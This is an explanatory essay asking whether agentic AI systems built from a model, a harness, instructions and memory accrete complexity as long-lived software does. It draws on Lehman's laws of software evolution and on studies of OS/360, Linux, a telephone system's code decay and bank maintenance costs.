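# Will agentic AI systems accrete complexity the way long-lived software does?

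## What is an agentic system made of, and what would it mean for it to accrete complexity?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes organisations that already use agents to process documents, answer customers' queries and write production code. Developers keep extending many of these systems after the first release by connecting new tools, writing more instructions and letting the agent keep notes from one job to the next.

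A system accretes complexity when successive changes add parts and dependencies faster than anyone removes or simplifies them. Conventional programs that stay in use tend to grow, a pattern best known from Lehman's laws of software evolution, and programmers often complain that old code is slow to change and hard to follow. Whether agents accrete complexity too depends partly on what one counts as the agent.

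*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, divides an agent into the model and the harness, which is everything else. Anthropic's *Glossary* divides the company's coding agent the same way, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Some writers, including Reid and colleagues, use a separate word, "scaffold", for the software that gives the model its tools and memory, but Barbaste and colleagues treat the two words as near-synonyms, and "harness" can cover both.

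*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets a stricter test. A harness must run a loop, give the model tools to perceive and change something outside itself, manage what text the model receives, and include at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys it. The loop lets the system continue past its first answer, and the control is needed to tell whether the agent did what it reports.

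### One request, from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows requests through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For example, a user might ask Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README.

The harness puts a lot of other text in front of that sentence before sending it to the model. This text includes general instructions, which Codex stores in versions for particular models, and tool definitions, each with a name, a description and a list of parameters. One tool runs shell commands, another updates a plan, and the user may have connected more from outside services. A further message lists the folders the agent may write to and says when it must ask permission. Then come the user's own standing instructions, which the harness gathers from several places, and a note giving the current directory. The request goes last. The instructions and tool definitions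 sent with a request make up the *instruction stack*.

Part of the stack usually comes from a *context file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where a project's maintainers write down their conventions, build commands and prohibitions.

The model replies with text that, in this case, names a tool and a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it and adds the output to everything it sent before. The harness then sends all of it again, because the model retains nothing between calls. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls, and the accumulated text can then outgrow the context window, which is the most text the model can handle in one call. Codex handles this by replacing the history with a shorter version.

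Some agents also have a *memory store*, where they save information in one session and read it in later ones. In Claude Code, the model writes notes for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index load at the start of every session. A *skill* is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a kind of task such as deploying a release. The harness normally shows the model a short description of each skill and loads the rest only when a task needs it.

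### Which parts can grow

The core of this machinery is a tiny loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a deliberately minimal agent built for teaching and research. Ark's loop takes up 18 of its 1,471 lines. The largest of Ark's main source files, at 346 lines, repairs, checks and applies the code changes that the model proposes. Valente had found that the model sometimes got the substance of a change right but the line counts in its header wrong, which made the change fail.

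Ark's system prompt, the standing text that tells the model how to behave, also grew, from 13 lines to 33. For example, the model was proposing changes to files it had never read, so Valente added a rule that it must read a file first. Ark is one person's teaching project, and its figures are no guide to commercial systems. But it is small enough that we can see most of the additions dealt with cases around the loop.

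People can extend three layers of an agentic system: the harness code, the instruction text, and the store of memories and skills. Code enforces a rule, while instruction text only makes the model likely to follow it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* calls an instruction never to edit a certain file "a request, not a guarantee", and recommends a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, for anything that must hold every time. The same prohibition can therefore be written in the code, the instruction text, or both. Memory differs from both because it can grow through use alone. An agent that writes its own notes may behave differently from one month to the next even though no developer has released a new version, and conventional programs seldom change this way.

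Developers who build on a commercial model, however, replace it rather than add parts to it. Valente started with two open-weight models from the Qwen family, found them unreliable at following Ark's protocol, and moved to a commercial OpenAI model in the final stage of development. De Macedo treats the freedom to switch models as a property of a good harness.

Swapping the model, however, leaves the other layers in place, including whatever developers added to suit the old model, and can disrupt them. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that a company using a vendor's model "rents part of the intelligence", and that a prompt or tool call that worked last week may behave differently after the vendor's update. This can happen without any change to the company's code. The model is best thought of as a dependency that can change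 while the rest of the system stays the same, and a new one may bring both better performance and new faults.

### Size, coupling and two kinds of complexity

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers customers' questions about orders. Each month the staff add one tool, one rule and one exception.

| Month | New tool | New rule | New exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Order lookup | Look up the order before discussing it | Gift recipients need not give an order number |
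| February | Refunds | Do not promise a refund after 30 days | Goods that arrived damaged |
| March | Address change | Confirm the customer's identity first | Parcels the courier has already returned |

Every entry is sensible. In March a customer writes that a gift she received six weeks ago arrived broken. January's exception lets the agent discuss the gift without an order number, and February's allows a late refund, but the refund tool needs an order number to work. Nobody who wrote the entries anticipated this case, so what the agent does next depends on how the model reconciles them.

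*Size* is the easy part to measure. One can count the agent's additions (36 after a year), its lines of code, or its tokens, the small units into which a model divides text.

In *Structured design*, Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) defined *coupling* as how strongly a connection ties one module of a program to another. Strong coupling produces what they called ripple effects, in which a change in one place causes an error in a second, and fixing that error causes another in a third. They were especially wary of data that many modules share. If M modules share N items of data, there are N × M × (M − 1) direct paths along which a change or an error can travel, so three modules sharing 25 variables have 150 such paths.

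An instruction stack is a bit like that shared data. The whole text goes to one model, so a sentence about refunds can affect an answer about deliveries. Among n additions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, so the retailer's 36 additions make 630 pairs. A second year at the same pace would bring the total to 72 additions and 2,556 pairs, about four times as many possible interactions from twice as many additions. These figures are upper limits, and most pairs will never matter to any customer. But the person writing the seventy-third addition cannot tell from the text which of the other 72 will interact with it in ways that matter.

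To limit how many parts of a program can affect one another, Stevens and colleagues advised splitting shared data into groups, so that each module has access only to what it needs. Agent developers can do something similar. Claude Code supports rules that load only when the agent opens matching files, skills that load on demand, and subagents that work on a delegated task with a separate context. But according to Anthropic, context files from several levels of a project all load together, and the model uses judgment where they conflict.

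Some of the complexity was unavoidable. Brooks (1987), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the difficulties of software into *essential* ones, which belong to the problem, and *accidental* ones, which come from how people happen to build the solution. Higher-level programming languages removed much of the accidental kind by sparing programmers the details of registers and disks, but they could not reduce the essential kind. Brooks expected essential complexity to grow much faster than a program's size, since a bigger program contains more different elements and the elements interact. He also counted as essential the arbitrary rules of the institutions that a program has to fit, because redesigning the software alone cannot remove them.

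By that standard, the retailer's exception for damaged goods is essential, because it comes from the returns policy and a human clerk would have to know it too. The rule about looking up the order first may be accidental, if the staff wrote it because an earlier model used to guess at order details. A better model could make that rule unnecessary. But people seldom record why they wrote a rule, so an employee who reads it two years later can't easily tell whether it states company policy or works around a fault in a model the company no longer uses.

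Brooks gave two reasons why successful software keeps changing: users who like it try it on new cases, and it outlives the machine it was written for. Both reasons also apply to agents, with the model in place of the machine.

### Technical debt

*Technical debt* is the extra work that design shortcuts cause later. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison to debt in a 1992 report on a financial application, and *Managing Technical Debt* quotes his original line: "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt." The interest is the extra time that each later change takes. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a talk, Cunningham describes paying off the debt by reworking the program until it looked as if the team had known from the start what it had learned along the way. Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, warns against taking the comparison too literally, since a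 team that neglects design to save time can become slower within weeks.

The retailer's debt is the reworking that nobody has done, such as turning a dozen scattered exceptions into one returns policy that the refund tool checks in code, rather than the 36 additions themselves. Hydari and colleagues describe nearly this situation as a "prompt cascade", in which teams add local instructions, such as "do not promise refunds", until nobody can safely edit the prompt. They say the better remedy is often to move some constraints into ordinary software. Hydari and colleagues define *agentic technical debt* as the liability that builds up when teams patch together prompts, memory, tool definitions and controls faster than they can validate and govern them. They distinguish this from the ongoing work of checking an agent whose output varies between runs, some of which would remain even in a system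 with no debt.

Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) use the same term in *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* for debt that arises from agents' autonomy, collaboration and adaptation. They work out how 31 kinds of debt already catalogued in AI systems would appear in an agent, for example as inconsistent memories or a failure that spreads from one agent to the next.

These papers supply vocabulary and hypotheses. Hydari and colleagues illustrate their ideas with an insurance workflow that one of them observed, while Tukur and colleagues reason from an earlier review and leave quantification to later research. A companion to the first paper, *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026), gets closer to measurement by listing signs a team could track, including conflicting instructions, unversioned tools, stale memories and growing prompt length. But counting a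 longer prompt as more debt assumes that growth makes a system harder to change, which still needs to be tested.

### The agent and the software it writes

It is also easy to confuse an agent with the code it produces. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main product is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. That code may become a mess while the agent stays exactly as it was. When Valente tested Ark on a small shop application, one task was to rename a function. Ark changed the definition but missed some of the places that used it, which left part of the shop program broken but made Ark itself no more complex.

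When agents write harnesses, the quality of their programming directly affects the complexity of the next agent. Codex, for example, wrote almost all of Ark's code, which Valente reviewed. In other cases, evidence that agents write bloated code does not by itself show that the systems that wrote it are bloated too.

### Three claims

To say that agentic systems accrete complexity as old software does is to make three claims, and they need different evidence.

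In the simplest sense, an agentic system accretes complexity when it grows. One can check this by comparing versions and counting the lines of code, instruction tokens, tools, skills and stored memories added, minus those removed.

Another is that the system becomes harder to change safely. The evidence would be that similar changes come to take more effort or time, or that more changes cause regressions, where something that used to work gets worse. Most of the difficulty is in making the change safely. Anyone can add a sentence to a prompt in a minute, however long the prompt is, but it takes longer to find out what else the sentence changed.

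The third is that the system becomes harder to understand and oversee, so the people responsible for it can no longer confidently predict what it will do or explain what it did. To measure this, one would have to give reviewers the system and its records and see how well they predict its behaviour or trace a failure to its cause, because a line count doesn't measure how well people understand the system.

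Growth alone doesn't prove either of the other two. Barbaste and colleagues studied Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines, whose reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, fall in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger. The scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the code in the large systems serves purposes other than finishing benchmark tasks. Barbaste and colleagues name safety, error recovery, cost management and extensibility. Some of that code may make a system easier to supervise. Ark uses 82 lines to record its runs, including requests to the model, its replies and the tools it used, and these records would help an auditor.

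A system can also grow while being maintained. Of the 150 commits, or saved sets of changes, in Ark's history, 37% restructured existing code and 13% added features. Difficulty can also rise without growth, if staff replace twelve clear rules with twelve that contradict one another, or if a vendor updates the model while the prompt stays the same. A team with very good tests might safely change its agent for years without being able to explain why the agent works.

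## What have studies found about how deployed software grows?

Research on how programs grow after release began at IBM, where the computer scientist Meir Lehman wrote a confidential study of the company's programming in 1969. IBM largely ignored the study and did not change its practices, according to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), a review of some forty years of work. Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady went on to study the records of one very large program.

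### OS/360, release by release

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, studied OS/360, the operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. By the mid-1970s it was about twelve years old and IBM had issued more than twenty releases of it. For each release, they recorded the number of modules, or separate parts, the number of modules programmers had worked on, and the number of days since the previous release. They left out the first release, because no outside users had yet reported faults, and had 21 sets of observations.

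The system grew nearly linearly, by about 200 modules per release. The programmers also worked at a nearly constant pace, handling about eleven modules a day despite new tools, new methods and changes in staffing. But each release changed a larger share of the system. Belady and Lehman fitted this share with the curve 0.14 + 0.0012R², where R is the release number, which gives 14% at the first release and 62% at the twentieth.

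If programmers work at a constant pace and each release involves more modules, releases must take longer. OS/360's releases did take longer, so the system grew steadily per release but more slowly each year.

Belady and Lehman measured complexity by the share of modules handled in a release, although they called this definition "clearly inadequate". A release may touch most of a system because its parts depend heavily on one another, or because managers planned a big release.

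Belady and Lehman also noticed what looked like a limit on growth. Nearly all releases added fewer than about 400 modules. Of the three that added more, one was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two brought delays and disappointing performance, and after one of them, release 20, the system split into at least two systems. Belady and Lehman suspected from this pattern that growth was partly outside the managers' control, though three bad releases of one system are weak evidence for a general limit.

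### Three types of program

Lehman first applied his conclusions to "large" programs, meaning those with big teams and several levels of management. But two programs of similar size could behave quite differently, so in 1980 he classified programs into three types instead.

An *S-type* program has a complete specification that does not change. An example is a program that finds every way to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Once it is correct, nobody needs to change it.

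A *P-type* program addresses a problem that people can state precisely but solve only approximately, such as forecasting the weather. According to *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of Lehman's 1980 paper of the same name, the critical difference from an S-type program is that people judge the result against the real world. If the forecasts are bad, the program has to change even though the problem hasn't changed.

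*E-type* programs, in Lehman's phrase, "mechanize a human or societal activity". Payroll systems and operating systems are examples. These programs become part of the world they were written for, and so change it.

Suppose a shop gives its customers a program for tracking parcels. People stop phoning to ask where their orders are, so the shop moves most of its telephone staff to other work. Customers then want the program to answer the other questions they used to ask the staff, about returns and missing items. Nobody could have listed these requests in the original specification, because the program's success created them. When the shop adds the new features, the same thing can happen again.

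Growth can also slow further growth. Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, describe how a program becomes harder to understand and has more errors as it grows, so repairs take up time that would have gone into new features. Growth then slows until the team has tidied up the code. The researchers saw this in the OS/360 data, where large increases in size were often followed by small ones.

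### The eight laws

Lehman published three "laws of software evolution" in 1974 and expanded the list to five by 1978 and eight by 1996. The final versions apply only to E-type programs.

| Law | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 1. Continuing change | People must keep adapting a program that is in use, or it will serve them less and less well. |
| 2. Increasing complexity | Changes make a program more complex and harder to change again, unless someone works to prevent this. |
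| 3. Self-regulation | Feedback keeps the program's growth close to a steady trend. |
| 4. Conservation of organisational stability | The organisation works on the program at a roughly constant rate. |
| 5. Conservation of familiarity | A release can add only so much before developers and users lose their grasp of the program. |
| 6. Continuing growth | Developers must keep adding capabilities to keep users satisfied. |
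| 7. Declining quality | The program will seem to get worse unless developers keep up with changes around it. |
| 8. Feedback system | Many people and groups shape the program through feedback at several levels. |

Lehman and colleagues used the word "law" loosely, to mean a regularity that arises from how organisations, managers and users behave. Programmers therefore can't escape these laws through better programming alone.

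The first law, continuing change, is easy to confuse with the sixth, continuing growth. If a courier company changes the format of its tracking numbers, the shop must adapt its program to keep an existing feature working, which is continuing change. If the shop adds a way to arrange refunds because customers want one, that is continuing growth. In practice the two overlap. A driver that lets an operating system use a new sound card is both an adaptation to new hardware and a new feature.

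Of Lehman's laws, the second is the closest to complexity accretion. In the 1974 version, a system's "entropy", or disorder, increases unless people do specific work to maintain or reduce it. Lehman later replaced "entropy" with "complexity" but kept the exception for such work. He expected disorder to build up because people who change a program care first about the feature they want, and usually pay less attention to whether the change fits the original design.

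Belady and Lehman had also offered a more formal argument, based on repairs. Each round of repairs removes some faults, leaves others and introduces new ones. The next round does the same to both the old faults and the new ones, so the number of possible histories a fault can have doubles each time, reaching 64 by the seventh stage. Belady and Lehman assumed this pattern rather than measuring it, but it shows how a program could become harder to repair even if its total number of faults stayed the same.

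### A test on commercial software

In the 1990s, Lehman and colleagues tested his laws of software evolution on Fastwire, Logica's financial transaction system. Over 21 releases, it grew from 977 modules to 2,699.

If complexity holds growth back, then a bigger system should grow more slowly for the same effort. Władysław Turski, a member of the team, expressed this as

sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + E / sᵢ₋₁²

where sᵢ is the size of release i and E is a constant that stands for the effort put into each release. Doubling the size cuts the growth to a quarter, so a team that could add 200 modules to a system of 1,000 would add only 50 to a system of 2,000. The square is there because the number of possible interactions between parts rises roughly with the square of the number of parts, as it did with the retailer's rules.

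The formula predicted the whole series well even when the team estimated E from just the first six releases, with an average error of about 75 modules. Lehman and colleagues counted this in favour of the second law. But a straight line fitted the full series about as well, and they preferred the formula partly on general grounds, such as that no system can grow for ever. They also inferred the complexity of Fastwire's code from a rather slight slowdown in its growth, without measuring it.

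### Linux grew faster as it got bigger

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, let researchers test these ideas on programs that no company controlled. In *Evolution in Open Source Software*, Godfrey and Tu (2000) examined 96 versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel grew from about 165,000 lines of code in version 1.0, released in March 1994, to more than two million by January 2000. Many of the contributors were volunteers working without a firm plan, so Godfrey and Tu expected growth to slow as the kernel became larger and more complex.

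It sped up. Leaving out comments and blank lines, they found that the size of the development versions closely followed the curve

Y = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

where Y is the number of lines and X the number of days since version 1.0. The slope of this curve is about 250 lines a day at the start and more than 1,100 a day by January 2000. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had predicted in 1999 that growth would slow as the kernel matured, and he was wrong about the next few years as well.

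Linux is clearly a counterexample to the formula that worked for Fastwire, but it less clearly refutes the second law, partly because of how the kernel is structured. More than 60% of the code consisted of device drivers, which let the kernel work with particular hardware. Drivers are often complicated, but they are mostly independent of one another, so a new one for a network card need not make a sound-card driver harder to change. Godfrey and Tu estimated that any one working copy of the kernel would include only 15% to 50% of the source files. The core parts, which nearly every copy needs, were small.

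The other reason is that Turski's formula assumes constant effort, while many more people came to work on Linux over the years, including employees of several companies. If enough new contributors join, a project can grow faster and faster even as each contributor finds the work harder. Line counts cannot show whether this happened with Linux.

### Why the average can fall while the total rises

Israeli and Feitelson (2010), in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, measured the complexity of the code in all 810 full versions of the kernel released between March 1994 and August 2008. The number of lines of code grew faster than linearly until about 2003 and closer to linearly after that.

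Their main measure was McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of points at which code can branch, plus one. A function (a named block of code that does one job) with no branches scores 1, and one with four "if" statements scores 5. The total for the whole kernel rose along with the amount of code, but the average per function fell. The median also fell, from 4 in 1994 to 2 from 2003 onwards, and the share of functions scoring above 10, a common warning level, dropped from 15% to about 8%.

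There is nothing contradictory about this. Take a program with ten functions that each score 6, and add twenty new ones that each score 2:

| | Functions | Total complexity | Average per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 60 | 6.0 |
| After adding 20 simple functions | 30 | 100 | 3.3 |
| After one old function also grows from 6 to 20 | 30 | 114 | 3.8 |

The average nearly halves by the second row, even though the ten original functions are as complicated as before and there are twenty more to understand. In the last row, one function has become much more complicated, but the average is still well below where it started.

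Much of this happened in Linux, where Israeli and Feitelson attribute the falling average mainly to the addition of many small functions. Meanwhile, the number of functions scoring 50 or more, which one published scale classes as "untestable", rose from 15 in version 1.0 to about 400 in version 2.6. These functions were a shrinking share of the kernel, but adding thousands of simple functions elsewhere doesn't make them any easier to change.

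Some of the improvement did come from deliberate work. One function, which handled requests to hardware devices, had grown to a score of almost 600 through a long list of separate cases. In 2000 developers replaced the list with a lookup table, and the score fell to 6. Israeli and Feitelson argue that a table is easier to read and maintain, which seems right, but the drop from 600 to 6 surely overstates the gain. The program still handled the same requests, and critics of the measure would object that the complexity had only moved into the table, where McCabe's method does not count it.

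A bigger limitation is that McCabe's measure covers only the complexity within functions, not the connections between them. Israeli and Feitelson left out the coupling that arises when functions share data, because it is very difficult to trace reliably in a program like Linux. The kernel as a whole could therefore have become more complex even as its individual functions became simpler, and their figures would not show it.

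### Which laws have held up

Israeli and Feitelson examined all eight laws and found the clearest support for continuing change and continuing growth. Code for particular processors and devices made up more than half of the kernel and grew along with the rest, which shows that developers kept adapting Linux to new hardware. The number of system calls, the basic services that programs can request from the kernel, also rose, though more slowly after 2003. Lehman and colleagues had also found support for both laws in Fastwire.

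The second law is much harder to assess because it is nearly impossible to refute. Rising complexity confirms it, and so does falling complexity, which is taken as evidence that someone worked to reduce it. Israeli and Feitelson make the same complaint about the seventh law, on declining quality. In Linux, a combined index of how easy the code should be to maintain rose over the years, and they concluded that continued work had prevented a decline. That may well be true, but the index alone can't establish it.

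To test the second law properly, researchers would need to record clean-up work separately from its result. They could then check whether complexity rises in periods when developers do little clean-up, compared with periods when they do a lot. Some version histories, including Ark's, make this possible by showing which changes restructured existing code.

The evidence is weakest for the laws about steady rates. Israeli and Feitelson write that the law of constant work rate, taken literally, is "patently false for Linux", since the number of contributors grew so much. The law fits better if work is measured by how often new versions appeared, or by what fraction of files changed in each, but a law that depends on such a choice of measure is not very informative. The fifth law, on familiarity, fits the small changes between minor versions but not the large ones between major versions.

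The main evidence for self-regulation was the ripple in the growth curves. Israeli and Feitelson suggest that Fastwire's ripple arose because major releases added a lot and the minor releases after them added little. The published figures support this. Fastwire grew by 1,722 modules, 1,348 of them in the six steps that began a new major version. A company's release schedule could produce that pattern without any hidden regulating mechanism.

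Other studies of open-source programs have found different growth patterns. Israeli and Feitelson cite a study of 8,621 projects in which an accelerating curve generally fitted better than a straight line, especially for the large projects. They also cite studies that found linear or slowing growth. Some projects stayed the same size or shrank for a time. The studies' curves are not always comparable, because some count modules and others count lines, and some plot size against time and others against release number.

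Herraiz and colleagues found that most of the apparent failures of the laws came from open-source software. This makes sense because the early versions of the laws described projects with several levels of management, at a time when companies sent out software by post and courier and had good reason to space out their releases. In *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013) followed two decades of development of glibc, a library of basic functions that many Linux programs rely on. They also concluded that some of the laws may not hold for it.

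There is good evidence that useful programs keep changing and usually keep growing, but poor evidence on how fast they grow. The evidence also doesn't show that growing complexity must eventually stop growth. Studies of code decay more directly address the separate question of whether individual changes become harder.

### What type of program is an agent?

Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues had to decide which type of program glibc was before they could apply the laws to it. The library implements published technical standards, which suggests a P-type program, but they classed it as E-type because people had to keep adapting it to keep it useful. The standards and the hardware it had to support kept changing, and in 1992 the developers of Linux were unhappy enough with its direction to start maintaining their own version, which they did for several years.

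By this standard, most deployed agents are E-type. The retailer's agent does work a clerk used to do, under policies the retailer revises, for customers who will ask more of it once they find it works. But a function in it that checks whether an order number has the right number of digits is close to S-type, and may stay the same for years. An agent built only to run a fixed benchmark also has little reason to grow, since its tasks and users don't change.

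For the others, the first and sixth laws carry over most easily, because they depend on users and surroundings rather than on programming languages. The seventh also carries over, perhaps more strongly than for ordinary software, since a vendor's update to the model can disrupt an agent that its developers have not changed. The second law gives a reason to expect complexity to build up where nobody works to remove it, but it doesn't show how much of that work agent developers do. The laws about steady work rates and limited releases are the least useful here, because they were weakly supported for Linux and a team that edits its agent's instructions every day hardly has releases in Lehman's sense.

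The sixth law concerns what a program can do. Researchers could use modules or lines of code as a proxy for this because developers of OS/360 and Linux generally had to write more code to add a capability. But an agent can gain a capability when its developers switch to a better model, without adding anything to the harness. The retailer's customers may well demand more every year, as Lehman would have expected, but the harness doesn't necessarily have to grow every year to satisfy them.

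## Does old software become harder to change and understand?

Counting lines and modules shows how much programmers have added to a system. To learn whether those additions made the system harder to work on, researchers had to measure how many files each change touched, how many faults followed it and how many hours people spent on it.

People who maintain old software rarely doubt that it becomes harder to change and understand. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) reports that nearly all the developers of one large telephone system felt its code was degrading and becoming harder and more expensive to maintain. The paper's measurements of the same system were less clear-cut.

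### Two ways for a program to age

In *Software Aging*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1994) argued that programs age, even though a program that is correct today will still be correct in a hundred years if its text stays the same. He gave two reasons.

One reason software ages is that its owners fail to update it, which Parnas called "lack of movement". His first software product, built in 1960, would still have done its job perfectly in 1994 if anyone could have found a Bendix computer to run it on. But nobody would have wanted it, because users had come to expect menus and instant responses. Lehman's law of continuing change describes much the same thing.

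The other is "ignorant surgery", which is damage from changes made by people who don't understand the design. A program's designer usually has a simple concept in mind, and a programmer who knows it can find the parts that a change should affect. A programmer who doesn't know the concept will probably make a change that conflicts with it. Anyone who works on the program afterwards has to know both the original concept and the exception to it. After many such changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program.

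Software can be hard to change even for programmers who understand it. The designers of the telephone system that Eick and colleagues studied had assumed that a subscriber's phone stays in one place, and many of the system's basic abstractions depended on this. When customers later wanted mobile phones, even a programmer who knew the design thoroughly had no easy way to add them. Parnas thought aging was inevitable because designing a program to be easy to change means predicting which changes people will want.

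A program becomes outdated if its owners leave it alone, but changing it may damage its structure. Parnas also explained why programs grow when programmers no longer understand them. A programmer has to understand existing code to modify it, so the easiest way to add a feature is often to write new code beside the old. The next programmer then has more code to search and more places to change.

Parnas argued from experience in a conference talk. He mentioned systems in which each repair introduced more than one new error on average, but offered no measurements of his own.

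### Fifteen years of changes to a telephone system

Eick and colleagues set out to measure code decay. They consider code decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of the change, the time it takes and the quality of the result.

Code has decayed only if it is harder to change than it should be, so code can be hard to change without having decayed. Changes may take longer in a program's tenth year than in its second because customers are asking for harder things. Some code is difficult from the start because its job is difficult. A program can also decay while becoming more valuable, because the changes that damage its structure add the features people pay for.

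Nobody can directly observe how hard a change should have been, so the researchers looked for symptoms. The system was about fifteen years old, more than 10,000 developers had worked on it, and each release contained about 20 million lines of code. They analysed one subsystem of about 2,500 files, using records of roughly 27,000 changes made up of 130,000 edits to individual files.

The clearest result was a rise in the share of changes that touched more than one file, from less than 2% in 1989 to more than 5% in 1996. Such changes tend to be harder because the developer has to ask colleagues about unfamiliar code and is more likely to disturb a connection between parts. Still, about 19 in 20 changes stayed within a single file in 1996.

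The researchers acknowledged that some of the increase may only reflect the growth of the subsystem. One of the organisations working on the system had also switched from giving each developer a set of modules to look after to giving each a feature, for which they changed whatever modules it needed. That could have made changes look wider in the records even if the code had become no more tangled.

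The researchers also drew maps that placed modules close together if developers often changed them at the same time. At the end of 1988, the map had two clear clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26. The distance between the clusters, relative to their spread, fell from 6.43 to 3.77 in the next year. By the end of 1996 it was 3.56, and no separate clusters were visible. The original division of the code had broken down, but nearly all the measured change happened in one year, before the steady rise in multi-file changes began. This looks more like the effect of a few large, unplanned additions than of gradual decay.

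To predict faults, the researchers gave each module a score based on its past changes:

F ∝ Σ e^(−0.75a) × log(L)

The sum runs over every earlier change to the module, where *a* is the change's age in years and *L* is the number of lines it added and deleted. Large, recent changes raise the score most. If developers made one 100-line change this week and another four years ago, the recent one counts about twenty times as much.

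Once the researchers knew a module's history of changes, neither its length nor the usual measures of its complexity improved their prediction of faults. A companion paper, *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (1998), likewise reports that the history of changes generally predicted faults better than measurements of the code did. In 19 successive versions of another system, Munson and Elbaum found a correlation of 0.65 between the amount of change and the rate of trouble reports, according to a literature review by the Information Technology Research Institute (2003).

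Old code that nobody changed was relatively safe. In a simpler version of the telephone model, code a year older than otherwise similar code had only about two-thirds as many faults. So "old software" is a slightly misleading name for the problem, because it is repeated change that predicts trouble.

Eick and colleagues took the fault model as evidence that changes cause faults. This is plausible but hard to establish from these records, because developers may also make more changes to modules that were already troublesome. The number of developers who had worked on a module made no difference to its faults, which fits poorly with the idea of ignorant surgery. If uninformed changes cause most of the damage, one might expect more faults in modules that many people had worked on. The researchers suggested that strict programming standards might explain the lack of a difference.

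The evidence on effort was the weakest. The company recorded hours only for whole features, such as call waiting, and the researchers had data on 54 of them. Features that touched more files took more work, and the model explained 38% of the variation in effort. Oddly, the model also linked more edits to less work, apparently because of about five unusual cases. *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases* (Graves and Mockus, 1998) described a way to estimate the effort of individual changes from such records.

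The feature model also left out dates, so it could not show whether a typical feature took more work in 1996 than in 1989. The evidence that the work increased is indirect. Changes came to touch more files, and features that touched more files took more work. Eick and colleagues thought the evidence for decay was persuasive overall. But they found no sign of "dramatic, widespread decay", and developers could still add features to a successful product after fifteen years.

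### What complicated code costs

*Software Complexity and Software Maintenance Costs* (Banker, Datar and colleagues, 1990) has better data on hours. It covers 65 maintenance projects that a large bank carried out between 1985 and 1987 on 17 systems written in COBOL, a language widely used in business. The average project took about 1,000 hours.

A big change to a simple system can take longer than a small change to a complicated one, so the researchers adjusted the hours for the size of each project, the programmers' skill and experience, their tools and methods, and whether errors increased afterwards. They then added three measures of complexity: the average length of a module, the average length of the procedures inside it (blocks of code that other parts of the program can call), and the share of statements that made the program jump to a distant part of the module.

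| Difference in the code | Estimated effect on an average-sized project |
|---|---|
| Average module is one statement longer | 0.6 hours less |
| Average procedure is one statement further from 45 | 15 hours more |
| Distant jumps rise by one percentage point | 140 hours more |

On these estimates, a project would take about 300 hours more on a system whose procedures averaged 65 statements than on one whose procedures averaged 45. Very short procedures also added time, probably because programmers had to follow more connections between them. Longer modules slightly reduced the time projects took. At this bank, then, how programmers had divided the code into procedures mattered more than how long the modules were.

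Banker and colleagues estimated that high complexity accounted for roughly 30% of the bank's maintenance costs, but the estimate comes from one bank and a model with 14 explanatory terms fitted to 65 projects. The study provides good evidence that complicated code costs more to change. But because it compared different systems over the same few years instead of following one system as it aged, it doesn't show that code becomes more complicated with time. The bank's staff did consider some systems from the mid-1970s harder to maintain than newer ones, but those systems may have been poorly designed from the start.

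An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving programmers the same work on different versions of a program. The Information Technology Research Institute review describes one by Gibson and colleagues, published in 1989, in which professional programmers did maintenance tasks on three versions of a COBOL system. Better structure reduced the total time and number of errors across the tasks, though not reliably on any particular task. The programmers didn't notice the differences in structure.

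That last finding should make us cautious about developers' impressions, including the near-unanimous feeling at the telephone company. Programmers who can't tell a well-structured version of a system from a worse one may also misjudge whether their own system has decayed. But the experiment used only one system, so it is fairly weak evidence either way.

*Software Development Practices, Software Complexity, and Software Maintenance Performance*, a study of 29 projects at a large retailer, found that using a code generator during development was associated with more complex software. The time a tool saves in writing a program may therefore be a poor guide to the program's lifetime cost.

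### Is it only size?

A serious objection to much of this research is that long pieces of code have more of almost everything. Take three invented modules:

| Module | Lines | Branches | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| C | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The number of branches and the number of lines both predict the number of faults perfectly, so these data can't show whether branching causes faults or longer modules just have more of them. Module C has ten times as many faults as module A, but a line in C is no more likely to be faulty than a line in A. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need modules of the same length with different numbers of branches.

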